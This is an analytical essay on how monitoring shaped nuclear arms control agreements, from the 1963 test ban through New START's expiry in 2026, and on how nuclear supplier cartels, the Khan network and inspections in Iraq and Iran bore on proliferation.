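Formal talks on banning nuclear tests began in 1958, six years after American officials had dismissed the idea. From then on, agreements to limit nuclear forces restricted some activities and left others alone, largely because of what each side could see the other doing. The number of parties can't explain the difference, because most of these agreements had the same two main parties.

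### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that tests in the air or the sea would be easy to detect from debris, sound and radio waves. A test deep underground produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The scientists had data from just one fully contained underground test, an American explosion in 1957 with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

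The scientists' method for telling explosions from earthquakes relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so all distant stations should record an upward jolt, whereas an earthquake should produce a downward jolt at some of them. The scientists recommended about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. The Soviet side expected about 20 such cases a year and the American side up to 100.

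Within months, American officials concluded from new test data from Nevada that the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes and too weak a signal from each bomb. Another American, Albert Latter, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion as much as 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavity. An American panel thought tenfold was more realistic, but opponents of a ban now had an argument that nobody could quickly refute.

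The talks came to depend on how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By late 1962 it wanted eight to ten, and The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that the figure had fallen to seven. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying on the way to a site and tried to clear up a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had hinted at two to four inspections, but the negotiator said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev replied that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to reach an agreement.

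Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The difference still affected the chance of catching a hidden test. American scientists thought in 1962 that 10 to 15 larger seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. Suppose there were 12 such earthquakes, inspectors chose sites at random, and a visit to a test site always exposed the test. Three inspections would catch a single hidden test 23 per cent of the time, and seven would catch it 54 per cent of the time. If the Soviet Union hid three tests in a year, the chance of catching at least one would be 52 per cent with three inspections and 88 per cent with seven.

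The gap had narrowed by April 1963, when a press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the latest Western offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw his own offer. Richards and Zavales also doubt that the US Senate would have approved a complete ban, even if the two leaders had agreed on the number of inspections.

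In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators completed a treaty in ten days that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no verification provisions, because each side expected to detect violations on its own. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the tester's borders. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

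Visibility therefore explains which tests the 1963 treaty banned, but not why the ban stayed partial for so long. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

### Counting what a satellite could see

The freeze on long-range missiles that Moscow rejected in 1964 would have required inspections because it limited the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately did not want inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about American warheads. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the two countries instead limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire the missiles. A satellite can count silos because they take many months to build and cannot move, but a country can hide a spare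 missile in a shed. The agreement on offensive weapons froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to better satellites. This explains well why the negotiators counted launchers, but only partly why they reached a deal. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although their coverage improved greatly over the decade. The Soviet Union had also caught up. A freeze in 1964 would have kept it behind the United States, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, while the 1972 agreement left it with more launchers.

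Limiting launchers did not limit the number of warheads each missile could carry. A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) can strike several places, and satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads are under its nose cone. The United States put three warheads on each of its new Minuteman III missiles, so replacing single-warhead missiles in 550 silos could raise the number of warheads there from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher.

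Poor visibility only partly explains this gap. In 1970 the United States proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections that it could expect the Soviet Union to reject. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such missiles, proposed banning their production and deployment but not their testing. The American proposal would have preserved an American advantage, while the Soviet proposal would have left the Soviet Union a chance to catch up. A ban on flight tests alone would have been easier to monitor, since each side could use radars and ships to observe warheads separating from a missile.

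SALT II, signed in 1979, used those tests to fill part of the gap. If either country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect its limits.

These agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites, so the parties had to keep the evidence visible. Under SALT I, neither country could interfere with the other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue. SALT II extended the ban on concealment to telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. A country could encrypt these signals only if that did not impede verification, and the two sides soon disagreed about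 when it did.

### Inspecting a factory without learning its secrets

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which both countries carried on vehicles. A crew could move one at night or hide it in a garage. During the talks that ended in 1983, the United States asked for "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site that might be connected with these missiles. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn the weaknesses of its permitted weapons.

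American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They worried about exposing stealth aircraft, radar and industrial processes, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. According to Coe and Vaynman, officials nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory.

When talks resumed in 1985, the hardest problem was a Soviet plant that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The missiles looked alike in their canisters and had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed a factory-gate X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage without revealing the rest of the missile. Inspectors could therefore check what left the plant without entering it or opening the canisters.

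Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much they needed to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganisation of Soviet forces in Europe. The politicians outvoted him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that opponents of inspections had mainly been trying to hide weaknesses. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing that inspectors go inside missile factories, which was more than the United States would accept.

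The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors verified the destruction, made short-notice visits and watched one factory gate in each country. The treaty also made new use of satellites by letting the United States ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages and display the launchers. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply.

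The scanner solved one problem, but the treaty also required the two sides to agree on the limits themselves. Before 1983, the United States had wanted to ban the missiles, while the Soviet Union had wanted British and French forces counted against the Western total. Gorbachev's government gave up that demand and accepted a complete ban. The ban made inspection easier, because a single missile outside an agreed disposal site would prove a violation.

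### Counting warheads under START

Negotiators applied this experience to long-range weapons in START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010. Both treaties limited warheads as well as missiles and bombers.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers allowed to each side | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads allowed to each side | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| How a missile's warheads were counted | A fixed number for each type | The number actually on board |
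| How a bomber's weapons were counted | As one, or a fixed number if it carried long-range cruise missiles | As one |
| Inspections | 12 kinds, plus permanent monitors at some missile plants | Up to 18 a year by each side |

Under New START, each country gave the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, with their locations and serial numbers. It also sent a notice when it moved or converted one. By early 2023 the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notices and carried out 328 inspections.

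To check the number of warheads, inspectors went to a base, received a list of how many were on each missile, and chose one missile. The hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads before the inspectors saw them. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning their design. If the hosts described an extra object as harmless, the inspectors could use radiation detectors to check that it was not nuclear.

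Inspecting one missile at a time can be enough to detect a violation when the limit is high. Suppose a country has 500 missiles and secretly adds a warhead to 50 of them, putting it only 3 per cent over a limit of 1,550 warheads. If ten inspections a year each examine one missile chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one extra warhead is 65 per cent in the first year and 88 per cent within two years. The same inspections would do little to find five hidden weapons under a limit of zero, because inspectors would not know where to go.

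New START did not limit warheads in storage or on short-range weapons. Stored warheads are small, and inspectors could verify their number only with access to the bunkers that hold them. The two countries could count more in 2010 than in 1972, but mainly weapons attached to something large.

### How long violations lasted

Large installations could escape notice for years. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required new early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outwards. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building one deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites did not find it until 1983, but this was still in time, because the radar never came into operation. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

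In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) add that the Soviet Union violated SALT II in two ways. It developed the SS-25 when the treaty did not allow it another new missile, and it encrypted test data. They note that neither these disputes nor the radar prevented the United States from signing the INF Treaty. Negotiators learned from the encryption dispute and, in START I, required both countries to broadcast nearly all their missile telemetry unencrypted and exchange recordings of it.

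The INF Treaty ended after a violation that was harder to detect. According to American officials, Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 at long range from a fixed launcher, then at ranges below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal until analysts established that both used the same missile. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, but watching one factory gate for ballistic missiles would probably not have revealed a cruise missile.

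The United States detected Russia's violation of New START immediately, because Russia refused to admit inspectors. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia declined to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States formally declared Russia in violation of the inspection rules, but the dispute was unresolved when the treaty expired.

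### Whether relations mattered more than monitoring

A sceptic could argue that governments agree to limits when they want to, and that monitoring by satellite or X-ray is a detail they settle afterwards. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both governments into seeking better relations. SALT I was signed during the détente of the early 1970s. The INF Treaty and START I came after Gorbachev took power, and New START came during President Obama's attempt to "reset" relations with Russia.

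Egel and Vaynman reply that states have reached agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good, and give the INF Treaty as an example. It is not a very strong example, because relations were hostile when the talks began but had improved considerably by the time the leaders signed. SALT I is a better example than its association with détente suggests, because President Nixon signed it in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies.

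The objection is right that good relations can make up for weak monitoring. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia promised to reduce their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, had no verification provisions. START I's inspections were still running, but they did not measure the warhead numbers that the new treaty limited. Relations also affect how much secrecy a government thinks it needs, as the Soviet change of mind about inspections shows.

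Relations between the two governments can't explain what their agreements covered. In July 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, although relations were the same for both kinds of test. In May 1972 they limited missile silos but not the warheads inside them. Political will explains the timing of these agreements better than monitoring does, but monitoring explains much of their content. Neither was enough alone, as the long delay in banning underground tests shows.

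### Why New START had no successor

New START expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. President Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned the offer down and that his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months. By December 2026 there were still no negotiations.

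China's arsenal is growing quickly but is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. At the start of 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because of this difference, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

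A third large power creates a problem that better monitoring can't solve. Equal limits give two rivals the same number of weapons, but if three countries are each limited to 1,550, each could face a combined 3,100 from the other two. Suppose the United States insists on matching Russia and China together, while Russia insists on matching the United States. Both demands can be met only if China has no weapons. An agreement is therefore possible only if at least one country accepts less than it considers parity.

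Several countries can still reach an agreement if some of them give up their weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were left in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and START I went from two parties to five. The treaty survived because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the weapons on their territory, and Russia had received all the warheads by the end of 1996. China does not have a comparable reason to give up its weapons.

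Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China as main obstacles to extending New START. Inspections under the treaty continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so bad relations alone did not end them. But during the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, citing Western hostility. Political hostility is therefore the best explanation for the loss of verification.

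The war is a weaker explanation for the end of the numerical limits, because Russia offered to keep them while it was still fighting. Russia gave up little by making the offer, which did not include inspections, but the United States could still have accepted it. American officials had demanded China's participation in 2020, and the next administration extended New START in 2021 without it. Later that year, researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 230 new missile silos under construction in China. After that, limits that bound only the United States and Russia were harder to defend in Washington. The growth of China's arsenal probably explains the American refusal in 2026 better than the war does.

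Washington may also have had a simpler motive. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), that Washington wanted to be free to put stored warheads back on its missiles. Gatilov was not a neutral source, but one more year of limits would still have left the United States with several times as many warheads as China, so the Chinese build-up did not force Washington to refuse.

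New weapons are the weakest explanation. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile that New START did not clearly cover, and the United States announced a large missile-defence programme, Golden Dome, in 2025. These would complicate a new treaty, but New START had already accommodated one new weapon, the Avangard glide vehicle, which Russia showed to American inspectors in 2019. Putin also made his offer after the United States had announced Golden Dome.

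China's silos also show that visibility does not guarantee an agreement. Outsiders found them within months and could count them from space, much as American analysts had counted Soviet silos before SALT I, but no agreement followed. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether the United States will give up 2,000 of its own. A cut that size would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times China's 2025 total. Xi Jinping's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it will negotiate, which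 may signal slightly more willingness to negotiate or may simply be an omission.

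## Nuclear suppliers and the spread of the bomb

While the United States and the Soviet Union argued over their own missiles, they also tried to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons. In February 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that eight countries might build a bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel (Robichaud 2023, in Asterisk magazine). Four of them eventually did. In March, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

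### What the treaty leaves to suppliers

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could not pass their weapons on and had to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their civilian programmes, in return for help with nuclear power. Robichaud counts 191 signatories, but France and China stayed out for more than twenty years, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

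The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, are mainly accounting. A state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, and inspectors check that none is missing. Safeguards cannot stop a state from diverting material to a weapon, but they may reveal the diversion early enough for other governments to act. The treaty also lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, so a country can get very close to a bomb without violating it.

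Suppliers can close part of this gap. Few countries in the 1970s could build an enrichment or reprocessing plant for export. If those few refused to sell, most others would struggle to make bomb material, whether or not they had signed a treaty. But every supplier has to refuse, because a buyer needs only one seller. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of agreeing to a dangerous sale, the chance that at least one agrees is 14 per cent with three suppliers, 30 per cent with seven and 79 per cent with thirty.

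Exporters began to coordinate in the 1970s. An informal group called the Zangger Committee worked out which items were most likely to help a weapons programme, and a 1974 "trigger list" set out what exporters should sell only under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group went further in January 1976. Its members agreed not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to require inspections of any they did sell. They continued to sell reactors, because a country with only a reactor cannot separate the plutonium it produces. After the 1991 Gulf War they also began requiring full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer accepts inspections at all its nuclear sites, including those it built itself.

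### Buyers, sellers and great powers

Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that competition among suppliers largely determined how far the bomb spread. Like the firms in Stigler's theory of oligopoly, rival suppliers are tempted to offer concessions. They may cut the price, which leaves the buyer more money for weapons work. They may offer a larger reactor, which makes more plutonium, or ask for fewer inspections.

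The great powers, which Gheorghe calls "thwarters", want to stop this, and their best tool is a cartel that holds every seller to the same rules. Whether they can form one depends on how many great powers there are and how hostile they are to one another. A single dominant power needs no rival's cooperation. Two powers can each control their own allies if they are willing to work together. If there are several, each may leave enforcement to the others. The number that matters in this theory is therefore the number of great powers that must agree to regulate the market, which can be much smaller than the number of states that want a bomb.

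| Great powers | Rivalry | Predicted control of sales | Period | States that acquired the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Intense | Weak | 1945–1974 | 7 |
| Two | Mild | Strong | 1975–1990 | 2 |
| One | None | Very strong | 1991–2014 | 1, while another gave it up |
| Several | Mild | Limited | – | – |
| Several | Intense | Very weak | – | – |

The seven were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. Gheorghe counts India from its 1974 test. Pakistan and South Africa followed. After the Cold War, North Korea acquired the bomb and South Africa gave it up.

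These counts fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The first three countries had the bomb by 1952, when there was hardly any market in nuclear technology. Excluding those three, four states acquired the bomb between 1953 and 1974, or one every five and a half years, compared with one every eight years between 1975 and 1990. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Gheorghe's trade data are more persuasive. She traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and found that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975. In the late 1970s, twelve countries without the bomb were seeking it, or had or were seeking the means to make one quickly. By 2014, Saudi Arabia was the only country still seeking those means.

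### India, South Korea and Romania

India used competition among suppliers to its advantage. In 1951 it agreed to study a reactor with France and let other governments know it had further offers. A British official worried about "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor. Canada sold India a larger reactor, with heavy water from the United States. Homi Bhabha, head of the Indian programme, visited Moscow while the Americans were arranging a further sale, and Indian officials told Washington what the Soviet Union might offer. An American firm helped design India's reprocessing plant. India refused IAEA inspections of the facilities it imported, accepting only separate arrangements with the sellers. It produced plutonium in 1964 and used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its 1974 test.

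South Korea began seeking the means to make a bomb in 1969, after President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant, and American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and had given up by 1981.

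Gheorghe treats this as a success for the cartel, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its guidelines only in the month that Seoul began to yield. The United States alone applied the decisive pressure, both to South Korea, which depended on it as an ally, and to two friendly supplier countries. Soviet cooperation probably made little difference, since Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Korea.

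Romania was more successful for longer. Its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, played British, French, American and other sellers against one another. In the late 1960s Canada's offer was so generous that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 France sold Romania hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American company had offered. France had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group about two years earlier. Romanian scientists used the cells to extract plutonium in 1985.

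Romania turned to a purely civilian programme after the revolution of December 1989. Gheorghe argues that it could no longer have obtained the equipment for anything else, and notes that by 1996 more than 80 per cent of its planned suppliers had left the nuclear business. But suppliers that leave because demand for reactors is low are not following a cartel's rules. The fall of the dictator who wanted the bomb explains the change at least as well.

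Her 2026 book, *Market of Doom*, applies the argument to more countries. Over thirty states have sought the bomb and ten have built it. Gheorghe argues that China, India and Israel took advantage of early competition among suppliers, while Brazil and Iraq came later, after suppliers had begun to cooperate.

### Whether suppliers deserve the credit

In *Article Review 136*, a review of Gheorghe's article, the political scientist Bryan Early (2020) suggests two other explanations. The first is that the whole set of non-proliferation rules became stronger over time, whatever the number of great powers, and came to include regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and a Security Council resolution requiring every country to control exports. The second is that suppliers did not understand in the 1950s how dangerous their exports were, and learned this from India's test. Since Gheorghe's first period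 ends in the year of that test, this second explanation and Gheorghe's own both predict a fall in dangerous sales at the same point.

Events in the early 1980s support Early's account. Relations between the superpowers were very bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but they kept cooperating in the Nuclear Suppliers Group without interruption, according to an expert whom Gheorghe herself quotes. Even intense rivals may work together if they want the same thing. An earlier article by Coe and Vaynman, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), treats the arrangement as collusion between the superpowers. Each wanted to prevent more countries from getting the bomb, and each had allies it could restrain. A treaty with 191 signatories may therefore have depended mainly on an understanding between two of them. That understanding was relatively easy to reach because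 neither had to give up its own nuclear weapons.

Early proposes a test. If Gheorghe is right, enrichment sales and nuclear weapons should spread rapidly over the 10 to 20 years after 2020, as several great powers compete. Some signs fit this prediction. China has sold reactors to Pakistan against the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, and the great powers can't agree on whether to admit India and Pakistan to the group. Saudi Arabia has sought bids from rival sellers, as India once did. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, argues that the United States is losing its dominance in nuclear exports, and with it the ability to set the rules. But the same nine states have nuclear weapons as in 2014, so the "sharp uptick" Gheorghe predicted has not come yet.

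Alliances, sanctions and military strikes were also obstacles to the spread of the bomb. Robichaud points out that the United States protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Gheorghe argues, however, that threats tend to fail when a country can still buy what it needs, because it can replace a bombed plant. It is hard to tell whether supply limits or security pressure led South Korea to back away from nuclear weapons, since the United States controlled both its supplies and its defence.

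A more basic objection is that most countries never wanted the bomb. Gheorghe's theory starts with states that have decided to seek it or the means to make it. The theory may explain why only ten of about thirty such states succeeded, but not why about 160 others never tried.

### Centrifuges that countries can build themselves

Supply controls work only on things that a buyer can't make. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The American wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on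 a single diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes. According to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges using technical and human resources that many developing countries now have. He thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Export controls can still slow the spread of better centrifuges and make things harder for a badly organised government such as Libya's.

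However, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the countries that have caused the most alarm, could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit foreign purchases, according to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*. Kemp could still be right, because a government in a hurry will buy what it could eventually have built. But Pakistan is the only country whose first bomb used uranium from centrifuges, and it started with stolen designs. No country has yet built its first bomb by the route that worries Kemp, using centrifuges it developed entirely on its own.

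If Kemp is right about the technology, lack of demand better explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but did not go on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that most such states seem satisfied to be able to build a bomb if they ever need one, and value good relations with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

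### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited the sites it declared. In 1987 it started a secret centrifuge programme elsewhere. Its leaders realised early that they needed foreign help, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how Iraq bought part of the German company H+H Metalform in 1987 and received equipment, components and expertise from it. German engineers helped Iraq build a centrifuge, which it tested days before the Gulf War began in January 1991.

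The purchases complicate Gheorghe's use of Iraq as an example of supplier discipline. Her article counts sales of whole plants and treats each exporting country as a single actor, so her trade figures would leave out the parts and knowledge Iraq bought from companies and individuals.

The discovery led the IAEA to create the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access. About 140 states had accepted it by 2023, but it is voluntary.

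Iraq faced much more intrusive inspections after the war, and its resistance to them is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples of the transparency-security trade-off. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived, and to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

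Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American intelligence still concluded in 2002 that they continued, mainly because Iraq had hidden them so well before. There was some logic to this, because finding nothing is weak evidence when inspectors would probably miss a secret programme. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a programme exists, and that inspectors would find it only 20 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance is still 55 per cent. If they would find it 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to 13 per cent. Giving inspectors enough access to make detection that likely might have prevented the invasion of 2003, but Saddam feared it would help his enemies kill him.

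### The Khan network and Iran

The best-known leak from the supply chain came from the Netherlands. In *The Gas Centrifuge and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) describe how Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs at Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company, after India's 1974 nuclear test. He used the designs and his European contacts to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, and later sold old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints. Iraq turned him down, fearing a trap, but Iran and Libya bought them. Libya gave up its programme after talks with Britain and the United States, and most of the equipment went to America.

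Pakistan's purchases of nuclear technology had made the country a source of that technology outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistani officials blame A. Q. Khan's exports on a rogue network, though some experts suspect the government was involved. In either case, the group's members could no longer cut off supply just by agreeing among themselves.

Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987 and kept its programme secret for 15 years, until sources outside government revealed it in August 2002. Wood and colleagues explain why centrifuge plants like Iran's are hard to find. They use about 160 watts per square metre, much like a restaurant, while the older kind of enrichment plant used 10,000 and gave off far more heat. Satellite images can therefore reveal some enrichment plants by their heat, but not many others. Centrifuge plants also leak so little gas that instruments can't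 detect it from more than a few kilometres away.

Even a plant that inspectors know about can quickly switch to making bomb material. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of uranium gas, so operators can empty the machines in less than an hour and start making weapon-grade uranium within days. A plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough for dozens of bombs a year.

Inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's declared sites until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran can now confirm where its highly enriched uranium is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access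 as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate of that stock as 440.9 kilograms. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities.

Iran declared a fourth plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Attacks hit Iranian nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. In the third quarter of 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

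Iran's stated reason resembles Saddam's private one. In *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV quotes the government as calling normal inspections "materially impracticable" while the country is under attack. After two rounds of attacks, Iran has grounds to fear what its enemies might do with inspectors' findings. But Iraq had no weapons left to reveal, whereas inspectors had measured Iran's uranium before they lost track of it. The bombing reduced both Iran's ability to enrich uranium and other countries' ability to see what it still had.

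### How long supply controls last

Some proposals would restrain AI through the few companies that make its chips, so the durability of nuclear controls is relevant to AI. Burr, in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, describes how the United States opposed Brazil's attempt to buy West German centrifuges in 1954. In 1960 the United States agreed with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret, but Khan copied the designs about 15 years later. According to the National Security Archive, which published their papers, American officials had foreseen the limits of secrecy. They advised in 1960 that classification could protect only the latest advances, and that exporters would also need safeguards and controls on uranium.

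A delay of that length can be valuable even if the technology still spreads. Suppose a government seeking the bomb has a 10 per cent chance each year of giving up, because it finds a protector, makes peace with a rival or loses power. A ten-year delay then gives it a 65 per cent chance of giving up before it succeeds. South Korea and Romania gave up while they still lacked enough bomb material, but Pakistan and North Korea used the extra years to find another route.

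Suppliers also have a commercial reason to cooperate. *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* reports that four firms dominate the enrichment market, partly because their governments have discouraged other countries from entering it. Those firms can earn more by selling enriched fuel than by selling enrichment plants. But this commercial interest gives other countries a reason to distrust the arrangement, and enriching their own uranium would not be very expensive. Wood and colleagues estimate that a national plant producing enriched uranium at three times the market price would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of nuclear power.

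When a few suppliers control the necessary equipment, they can therefore restrict a country's access without its consent, but only if they all cooperate. These controls worked best on countries that depended on a great power and could not make the equipment themselves, and they failed when a single member, company or employee broke them. For the basic centrifuge, they were a serious barrier for perhaps 15 to 30 years after 1960. Since then, they have mostly added cost and delay for governments that still want a bomb, and the number of nuclear powers has stayed low largely because few governments want one.

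## Biology, chemistry, warships and ozone

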